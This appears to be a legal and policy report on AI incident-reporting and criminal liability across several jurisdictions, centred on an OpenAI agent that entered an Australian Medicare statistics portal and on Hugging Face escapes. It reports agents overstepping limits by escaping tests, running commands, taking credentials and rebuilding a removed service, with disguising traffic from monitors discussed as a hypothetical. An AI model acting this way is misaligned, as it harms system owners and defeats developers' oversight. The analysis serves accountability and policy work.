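| South Korea | Not defined in the Act | None in the Act | None specified in the Act for individual incidents |

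The EU deadlines start when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, while California's start when the developer discovers the incident. New York also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

The developer's first report to the AI Office has to identify the victim or affected group and describe the chain of events. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Office may therefore know whose server an agent entered, but neither the Act nor the EU's AI code of practice requires the developer to tell the owner.

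### Three events under the four laws

Suppose a large American developer sells a model that all four laws cover. It has signed the EU's AI code of practice, and the events take place in February 2027, when the RAISE Act is in force.

| Event | EU | California and New York | South Korea | Notice to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report | No deadline in the Act | The developer is the victim |
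| A customer uses the model for ransomware against a Singapore hospital | Report within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible | No report | No deadline in the Act | Not required |
| An agent under test enters a stranger's server and does no damage | Probably no report | Only if it deceived the developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | No deadline in the Act | Not required |

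#### Stolen weights

Signatories of the EU's AI code of practice would have five days to report the theft of the weights. A developer that had not signed could argue that the Act's own definition requires serious harm, and that copying a file has not yet harmed anyone. The AI Office could reply that the weights are extremely valuable property.

In California and New York, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model only if the theft leads to death, injury or another kind of catastrophe. Thieves could hold one of the world's most capable hacking tools for months before the developer had to tell either state. Hospitals and banks they might attack would have no right to a warning at any stage.

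#### A customer's ransomware

A criminal with an ordinary account gets the model to help break into a Singapore hospital. The attack encrypts the hospital's records, stops surgery for three days and costs US$20 million, but nobody is seriously hurt.

The developer should report the attack to the AI Office, because the EU's AI code of practice covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly and does not expressly require the victims to be in Europe. The deadline is two days if a three-day disruption counts as "irreversible", and five days if it does not. Since this is unclear, it would be safer to report within two days.

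However, the deadline may never start. The hospital can see that someone encrypted its records, but probably not which model they used. The developer would have to connect its customer's account with the attack, which it could do only if it monitored how people used the model.

The attack is far too small to require a report under the American laws. Even an attack that caused $2 billion of damage might not require one if the criminal had supervised the model throughout. The developer would find it much harder to argue that it didn't have to report such an attack if the criminal had typed one instruction and left the agent to do the rest.

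The hospital must still telephone CSA within two hours if the records system is CII. CSA would hear about the attack from the hospital, and the AI Office might hear about it from the developer, but neither the AI Act nor Singapore's Cybersecurity Act requires anyone to combine the two reports.

#### An agent under test

An AI agent taking a hacking test might find a route to the internet, enter a small company's server, list some files and leave. Under the EU's AI code of practice, this is arguably a cyberattack, but the breach must also be serious, and this one caused no harm. The developer would more likely treat it as a near miss, which it must consider when reassessing the model's risks. If the near miss seriously undermined the case for the model's safety, the developer would have to update its Model Report.

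In California and New York, whether an agent's escape from a test counts as a critical safety incident depends on how it got out. If it used a connection that an engineer had left open, the escape fits none of the listed incidents. If it disguised its traffic to avoid the developer's monitoring, the item on deception might apply, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that the test was designed to produce this behaviour, but that argument would be weak if the test measured the agent's ability to attack a practice target, not its willingness to deceive the developer.

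The server's owner might never find out. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health system, and the four laws would have treated a private company's system the same way.

#### Whether a foreign government would hear

An American developer that reports an incident to the EU's AI Office already notifies a foreign authority, but that authority may not be in the victim's country. California law allows state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, the Governor, the Legislature and state agencies, but has no provision for sharing them with other countries.

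California's 24-hour rule comes closest to requiring developers to notify foreign authorities. The developer must tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the law does not limit this to US authorities. If an AI agent were interfering with ventilators in Singapore, the appropriate authority could well be Singaporean. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not cover most break-ins.

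### The first EU investigation

The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer can be punished just for refusing to provide information or giving misleading answers, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. These powers are more useful against foreign companies than those of Singapore's Commissioner, because large developers have customers, revenue and a legal representative in the EU.

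The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their models had entered outside organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

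*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts escapes from tests outside the Act, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) likewise identifies it as the main legal doubt. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit it well.

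The AI Office can reasonably reply that signatories of the EU's AI code of practice have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code also anticipates that models will try to escape, since it requires isolated environments to prevent this. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes. The AI Office's position is stronger if the escaped model was already on sale, or closely resembled one that was, because the incident is then evidence about a product that the Act clearly covers.

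OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later and is named after a public software library. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

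### What developers and critics say about the thresholds

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law. The company called the bill's computation threshold an acceptable starting point but acknowledged that it might not cover some powerful models. Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

A computation threshold is practical because a developer can usually predict before training whether a model will cross it. But computation is only a rough guide to how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and a smaller model trained mainly on hacking could be more dangerous than a larger one trained on a broad range of material. ITIF, an information-technology think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, calls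 South Korea's computation threshold a blunt tool in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and would prefer rules based on performance.

Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" because its safety duties covered so few systems, while industry argued that it would damage competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

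A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could publish the weights of a model that excels at hacking without writing the safety framework that California requires of its larger rivals. California's legislators acknowledged in the Act that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

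Other critics worry more about verification. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups also want the AI Office to go beyond information requests and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market.

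By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether others can verify this.

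## A worked case: the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing the agent at the time, and told the government almost three months later. The main facts are hardly in dispute, because OpenAI has admitted the access and the government has published its own emails. Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, so it is hard to say who, if anyone, broke the law.

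### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports, citing the company's statement, that the model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI expected it to find the answer in published statistics.

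Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June. Some reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

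OpenAI's review found activity at four public bodies, which Gibson lists:

| Body | What the agents reached | What they did not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The agent also ran commands and wrote files | Individual patient or client records |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Website configuration, operational jobs and logs | Individuals' crime records |
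| Victorian Department of Health | Settings of a reporting system, and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records, or survey answers that identify anyone |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public already | Individual medical records, or anything behind the access controls |

OpenAI says it is unclear whether the Victorian agency meant to leave its information open, so only the first row is plainly a break-in.

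Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, told reporters on 24 September that the impact was "relatively minor" and that the system had not been compromised in any way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He was right that patients' records were safe. But four days later OpenAI acknowledged that its model had run commands, taken credentials and written files on the service, which most security teams would call a compromise. OpenAI's account had also changed, since its email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials.

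Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the narrower claim that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of Services Australia's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The published facts are consistent with that.

### OpenAI's delay and the government's

The Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of that delay and the government for the last nine.

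| Period, in Australian time | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had documented it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | OpenAI's email sat unread |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia checked the email's claims, then told the Australian Signals Directorate |
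| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news travelled to the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials |

The 54 days reflect poor monitoring, since OpenAI found the break-in only when it went back over billions of training and test runs after a more serious incident in July. OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days, which are a minimum because the documents establish only that it had recorded the incident *by* 12 August. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company should have handled its response better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account.

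OpenAI also delivered the news poorly. It emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff could easily have mistaken the email for another hobbyist's report of a flaw. Albanese called this manner of notification unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Marles said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the matter when the two met earlier in September.

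The government was also slow. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and a weekend passed before its staff began to test whether the flaw was real. The email offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny, relaying the *Guardian*, says the agency did not contact OpenAI until 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived. In Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026), the minister responsible said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day.

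Services Australia's testers confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was still open, so anyone else who found it could have used it during the four weeks when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not.

### Hugging Face and the other disclosures

The July incident was the break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* takes its dates from an account OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission but did not understand what that implied. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July after rebuilding the affected service, and agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

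Hugging Face found the intruder without help. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, and OpenAI identified its own agent as the intruder five days later. Services Australia never noticed its intruder. Whether a victim detects an intrusion depends on how well it monitors its systems, and a small company may monitor them less well than either organisation.

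On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that the models were in a partner's test environment and that there had been a misunderstanding about whether it had internet access. *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, by Brangham and Norris, reports a similar event involving Meta.

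More cases may emerge. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any within days.

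### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

#### Australian law

Probably no Australian statute required OpenAI to report the break-in. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act binds operators of critical assets, but OpenAI did not operate the portal, and a website of public statistics is unlikely to be a critical asset. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires reports only of ransom payments.

The Privacy Act 1988 comes closer to applying. An organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Here the information consisted of aggregate statistics and system files. Even if the agent had read patients' records, the duty would have fallen first on Services Australia, which held them. The credentials might count as personal information if they identified particular employees, but Services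 Australia held those too.

These three Acts therefore did not require the 10 September email. Albanese and Marles called the delay unacceptable, which is a political judgement, and the taskforce they set up has to consider whether the law is adequate.

#### The European, Californian and Singaporean rules

Two of the other regimes could apply to OpenAI directly, since it is headquartered in California and sells its models in the EU. Singapore's rules would matter only if the portal had belonged to a Singapore agency.

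| Rules | Who reports | Do they cover these facts? | Deadline if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the EU's AI code of practice | The developer, to the AI Office | Doubtful | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the state | No, on what is public | 27 August |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | The owner, to CSA | Only if the portal were CII or another system the Act covers | Two hours after the owner became aware |
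| Singapore's PDPA | The organisation that held the data | No | None |

The first two dates are counted from 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 24 days after the European date, and even an earlier email to the victim would not have satisfied the European rule.

OpenAI has two arguments that the European rule did not apply. The first is that the model was experimental and never meant for release, so the AI Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market fits well. The second is that the rule covers only serious breaches, and this one exposed statistics that the Australian government has since published. The AI Office could reply that an outsider running commands on a national agency's server is a serious breach, whatever the files contained. The first argument is weaker in the Hugging Face case because one of the two models involved was already publicly available, as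 PBS reported in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

California's definition requires a death, an injury, a catastrophe or a model that deceives its developer. The agent that entered the Medicare portal did something OpenAI had not authorised, but nothing published suggests that it hid this from OpenAI. The Hugging Face agents are a harder case, since they rebuilt an unauthorised message board after OpenAI had replaced the service it ran on. If that counted as deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the 15-day deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. The deadline would have fallen in mid-June if discovery came in late May, when a team first saw an agent online, but in early August if it came on 20 July, the day before OpenAI went public.

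A Singapore agency in Services Australia's position would have faced the hardest questions about its own conduct. If its portal had been connected to CII, the agency should have telephoned CSA by 4.12 p.m. on Friday, two hours after staff opened the email. It would have struggled to argue that it had only an unverified tip until its testers confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, because a well-known company had admitted in the email that its own model had been inside the portal. The PDPA would not help, because it does not apply to public agencies.

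### Whether anyone committed a crime

If an OpenAI employee had typed the commands, a prosecutor would have a simple case under either country's law. Because an agent ran them, the prosecutor has to find a person or company that had the state of mind the offence requires.

#### Singapore's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1993, a person commits an offence by knowingly causing a computer to perform any function for the purpose of securing unauthorised access to a program or data, whether or not they obtain that access. A human who did what the agents did at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the access controls held, would therefore be as guilty as one who got in. The maximum penalty for a first offence that causes no damage is a S$5,000 fine and two years in prison.

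OpenAI's engineers knowingly caused computers to run the agent, but their purpose was to get an answer from published statistics, and section 3 does not cover carelessness.

The section 5 offence could be easier to prove. It covers anyone who does an act that they *know* will cause an unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, and adding a file is a modification. The person need not have a purpose or a particular computer in mind. A developer that had seen its agents write files on strangers' servers and ran the agents again unchanged would face some risk of liability under this section.

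A security test is different because the engineers want the agent to break into a practice target that they are entitled to attack. It attacks a real one instead because somebody left a connection open. A prosecutor could argue that the engineers acted for the purpose of securing access and were only mistaken about whose computer it was. The engineers would answer that they believed the access was authorised, and Singapore's Penal Code generally excuses a person who acts in good faith on a mistake of fact. To establish good faith, they would need to show reasonable care, so a developer that never checked for an open connection has a weaker defence than one that checked but missed it.

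#### Australia's Criminal Code

The closest Australian offence is in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. It applies when a person causes unauthorised access to restricted data, intends to cause that access, and knows that it is unauthorised. Restricted data means data behind an access control system. Marles compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not particularly high, but even a weak access control system meets this definition. The Victorian data might not qualify if the agency had in effect left it without access control.

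Causation is easy to prove because the Code treats a person as causing access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and launching the agent surely does. Intention is harder to prove, as Sparke Helmore also conclude about a model that acts of its own accord. Section 477.2 creates a more serious offence of unauthorised modification of data, which carries up to ten years in prison. Recklessness about whether the change impairs the data's security or reliability is enough for this offence, but the prosecution must still prove that the person knew the modification was unauthorised.

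Prosecutors have one possible argument under the Code's definition of intention. A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about, or if they are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If, hypothetically, one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a developer that knew this and started two billion runs could expect about 20 break-ins, though it could not say where or when. A prosecutor could argue that the developer was aware that break-ins would occur. A court might well answer that a statistical forecast about unknown victims is recklessness, and that Parliament chose a stricter standard for this offence. No developer has admitted to knowing such a rate, so the argument is for a future case, though each new disclosure makes it easier to make.

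#### Reaching a company abroad

Both statutes extend to conduct overseas. The Singapore Act covers offences against computers in Singapore and offences that cause or risk serious harm there. The Australian offences apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, but the Attorney-General must consent before a foreigner who acted entirely overseas can be prosecuted. Both statutes reach further than the Cybersecurity Act's powers, which may stop at Singapore's border. But the evidence and the people would still be in California, and Sparke Helmore expect difficulties with jurisdiction and with the time it takes to collect evidence.

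#### The company's state of mind

Because a company has no mind of its own, a Singapore court would normally look for a guilty state of mind in the people who direct it, or in someone to whom they have delegated the relevant part of its business. If none of these people intended the agent to enter the portal, the company did not intend it either.

The Australian Code goes further by putting a company at fault if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. They have rarely used these provisions, but the provisions suit this problem better than the Singapore approach does. The main complaint about OpenAI is that it ran an experimental model with live internet access and weak monitoring,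 and the organisation made that decision rather than one engineer.

Even so, the provisions attribute fault to a company for an offence that an employee, officer or agent physically carried out. Here an "agent" is somebody with authority to act for the company, such as a contractor. To convict the company, a court would have to treat the engineer who launched the run as the person who caused the access, and then treat the company's lax testing as permission. A court could do so, but a defence lawyer would argue that nobody can permit an event they did not foresee.

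A company convicted under section 478.1 would face a small fine, at most about A$198,000 at the rates that applied in June. The conviction would matter more for the company's reputation and its chances of winning government contracts.

#### Tools with lawful uses

Both countries also punish people who supply hacking tools. Singapore's offence covers any program "capable of being used" to commit one of the Act's main offences, which includes every frontier model and every web browser. However, the supplier must intend somebody to use the program for an offence. The Australian equivalent, in section 478.4, works in much the same way.

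A developer that sells a general-purpose model, knowing that a few customers will misuse it, does not intend the misuse, but someone who adapts an open-weight model to write ransomware and sells it on a criminal forum does. A firm that strips a model's safeguards and advertises it to "security researchers" without checking who they are falls between the two. A prosecutor would look at the firm's advertisements, customers and price. These distinctions do not affect the Medicare case, because OpenAI did not supply the model to anyone.

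#### Why the offences fit badly

Criminal law already deals with people who act through someone or something else. A thief who tricks a child into carrying a bag out of a shop has stolen it, because the child is an innocent instrument and the thief has the guilty mind. By the same reasoning, a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a hospital's computers is guilty of the attack.

The Medicare case reverses this pattern. The instrument, here the agent, acted in a way that looks purposeful, because it was looking for a number, met an obstacle and went round it. OpenAI's people were innocent in the narrow sense that they did not intend the result. The agent cannot be guilty, and the prosecution cannot combine its apparent purpose with a person's act of pressing "run" to make up one offence.

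### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Singapore's Court of Appeal has had to decide how to assess knowledge when a program acts, though in a contract dispute, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software had automatically placed the matching buy orders for customers whose positions it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

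Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. No one at B2C2 knew anything about the trades as they happened, because the program traded by itself. The majority, four of the five judges, therefore considered what the programmer knew, from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. They reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it did only what its programmer had set it to do.

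B2C2's programmer had set the price of 10 bitcoin in advance, for times when the program had too little market data. The judges asked whether the programmer had known that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found that the programmer had not known this, and the contracts remained valid.

#### Applying it to the Medicare agent

A literal application helps OpenAI, because its engineers set the agent to look for public statistics and nothing published suggests they knew it would do anything else. What OpenAI learned by 12 August does not count, because the access had ended in June.

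But this reasoning is hard to apply to the OpenAI agent. In *Quoine*, a human had considered the situation and chosen a number for it, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose what the agent should do when a government website refused it data. A model's behaviour emerges from training on an enormous number of examples, so a judge could not find the engineer's decision in a line of code. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

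Determinism also matters less than the majority's wording suggests. A developer can configure many models to give nearly the same output each time for the same input. This would make the Medicare agent more predictable to someone who had already run that exact task, but it would not help the engineers predict what the agent would do on a task they had never run. It is better to ask whether a human foresaw the kind of thing the program did. Read that way, the case is useful against a developer that has had earlier incidents. A developer whose agents have broken into three organisations knows more when it starts its next test than OpenAI did in June, and "up to the time of the access" covers everything it has learned by then.

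The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and any trader would have seen that a price 250 times too high was an error. The same test suits an AI agent quite well, because any engineer who read the Medicare logs would have recognised a break-in, and a court wouldn't have to search for knowledge that nobody had. It could hardly support a conviction, though, because it is unfair to imprison someone who was not at fault, while undoing an absurd trade is fair to both sides even if neither was at fault.

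*Quoine* is about the law of mistake in contracts. A criminal court in Singapore could use its reasoning but need not, and the decision does not bind Australian courts.

### Suing for negligence

Negligence fits the facts better because it concerns carelessness and does not require intention. The claimant has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard of care, and caused it a loss that the law compensates.

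Services Australia could make a good case that OpenAI fell short of the standard of care. OpenAI ran an experimental model on the live internet without its usual safeguards, and took almost two months to notice what the model had done. It has since added network restrictions and more monitoring, so better precautions were evidently available. Under the civil liability statute in New South Wales, for example, a court could not treat those improvements in themselves as an admission, but it could hear expert evidence that a careful developer would have made them earlier. OpenAI would reply that in June no developer had publicly reported an escape of this kind, but the late-May warning in the Hugging Face tests weakens that reply.

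The duty of care is harder to establish, because OpenAI and Services Australia had no prior relationship and the loss is purely financial: staff time, an investigation, and the cost of closing the portal and moving its data. Australian courts are reluctant to compensate that kind of loss. They give weight to whether the victim could have protected itself, and Services Australia could have fixed the flaw. Its failure to do so would also reduce its damages if it won.

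Singapore's courts apply the same test for a duty of care to every kind of loss. They ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a sufficiently close relationship, and whether any policy reason weighs against a duty. Such a relationship is not obvious when the harm is to a stranger's server. A court would be much more likely to find a duty, at least to the patients, if an escaped agent shut down a Singapore hospital's records and patients were injured as a result.

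The 29 days of silence could support a separate claim. The law does not generally require people to warn strangers about a danger, but it is stricter with those who helped to create it. OpenAI had not created the flaw in the portal, but its agent had found it, used it and taken credentials, and OpenAI was then the only party known to be aware of it. If criminals had used the same flaw on 1 September, Services Australia could have argued that a prompt email would have prevented the loss. Without such a loss, it could recover nothing for the delay.

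Individual Australians have even weaker grounds to sue. A new right to sue for serious invasions of privacy covers only intentional or reckless ones, and the agent did not read anyone's records. Sparke Helmore add that an individual would struggle to get evidence of what an AI company had done.

Evidence would be a problem for Services Australia too, though a smaller one. Parliamentary privilege largely prevents a litigant from relying in court on Kwon's apology to the inquiry. That privilege does not cover the apology OpenAI published on its own website, in which the company admits that the models accessed the sites in ways they were not authorised to. A civil judgment would also be easier to enforce in California than a regulator's fine, because the state's courts usually enforce foreign judgments for damages but generally will not collect another government's penalties.

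### Investigations so far

The Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law, and Albanese has said the inquiry will consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. The inquiry will also examine why Australia's security agencies did not detect the agent. A 1 December article in Information Age describes the taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies, and plans for AI safety legislation in 2027, but mentions no charges.

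In the United States most of the attention has gone to Hugging Face:

- On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, and complained that it had failed to detect and stop the attack as it happened.
- On 4 August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents. State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asserts that the company may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.
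- On 10 August, 29 members of Congress demanded OpenAI's logs, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about its three incidents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*.
- In September two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, sent OpenAI separate lists of questions with deadlines of 24 September and 1 October, as TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports.

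The attorneys general have perhaps the most promising approach. Under consumer-protection law, they do not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. They can try to show that a company misled people about how safely it tested its products, using its published statements as evidence. That would do little for Services Australia, which had bought nothing from OpenAI, but it would let a court examine how OpenAI tested its agents without first deciding what an agent can intend.

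## Whether developers should have to report, and how a law could make them

Singapore's law requires the owner of a critical system to report a break-in, but not the developer whose AI agent broke in. The government could keep relying on owners to notice intruders, or it could make developers report break-ins they discover before the owners do. Since the Medicare incident, Singapore has asked developers to report voluntarily, and Australia has announced that it will require them to.

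### What Singapore has asked for

When MP Alex Yam asked on 7 October 2026 whether developers had to report incidents promptly, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How spoke mainly about attackers, who have no reason to report themselves. AsiaOne reports that he put the onus on Singapore's own organisations, especially those that run CII, and said that the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules, but he did not commit to extending them to developers.

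Six days later K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, went further. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore and other countries had asked companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to disclose AI incidents in full and immediately. Shanmugam said governments needed to know "in real time", because the companies would know what had happened. He found the companies generally cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress".

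Shanmugam conceded that a defender may lack information that only the developer has. Tan's answer left this out but does not contradict it. A developer can ignore Shanmugam's request without breaking the law.

### How far Tan's argument goes

Tan is right that criminals will not report themselves. A reporting duty would not have helped the victims of the August print-server campaign, because the attacker used an open-weight model that no developer was monitoring. Most attacks on Singapore are probably like this. If the government could take only one measure, it should choose better defences.

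But it can have both. The argument shows only that reporting is not enough on its own. Drivers have to report accidents, even though a thief in a stolen car will not. The duty is still useful because most drivers are not thieves, and developers whose agents escape by mistake are not acting maliciously either.

Owners also need a report even if their defences are good. Services Australia never noticed its intruder, and could have closed the flaw about four weeks sooner if OpenAI had reported the break-in as soon as OpenAI discovered it. Even an owner that detects an intruder may not know which passwords the intruder copied or whether it left files behind, and the developer can check both in its logs.

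Developers also test their most capable models before anyone else can use them. An agent that escapes from such a test may be better at breaking into systems than anything criminals have, and defenders will have had no chance to prepare for it. These incidents may be few, but the owner of the affected system is least likely to notice them.

### What Australia has decided

Australia's government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare incident in September, and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November and the review itself later. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. The department expects more incidents, and argues that the government needs prompt, detailed information from developers because they can see most of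 what their models do.

The government accepted all the recommendations and announced six planned obligations for developers. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, reports that developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change.

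Several of the recommendations ask the government only to "consider" or "explore" a measure, so accepting them commits it to little more than that.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can impose significant penalties | Announced, but needs legislation |
| A duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents | Announced, with no published deadline |
| Time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents | To be considered |
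| Legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses | Options to be explored |
| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules | To be considered |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | To be considered |

Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, already talks as if mandatory reporting were settled. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White quotes him as saying that it would ensure reporting "occurs immediately". The government would find it hard to abandon the idea now, but developers cannot prepare to report "immediately" until a law defines an incident and sets a deadline in hours.

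The timetable is also loose. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* refers to developing national laws by early 2027, and Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, says the government plans to introduce them in Parliament that year. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has set no date.

The announced duty is only to tell the government. If an agent entered the server of an accounting firm in Perth, nothing announced so far would require anyone to tell the firm. The gap is easy to miss because the government was also the victim in the Medicare case.

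#### The "failure to prevent" offence

Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would not need to prove that a company intended its agent to break in. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company can be guilty when somebody working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

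A court would then examine how the company tested its agents. There is usually better evidence of this than of what an engineer intended. Parliament would still have to define "harmful conduct". Copying public statistics from a weakly protected website might not qualify. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The *Guardian* reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

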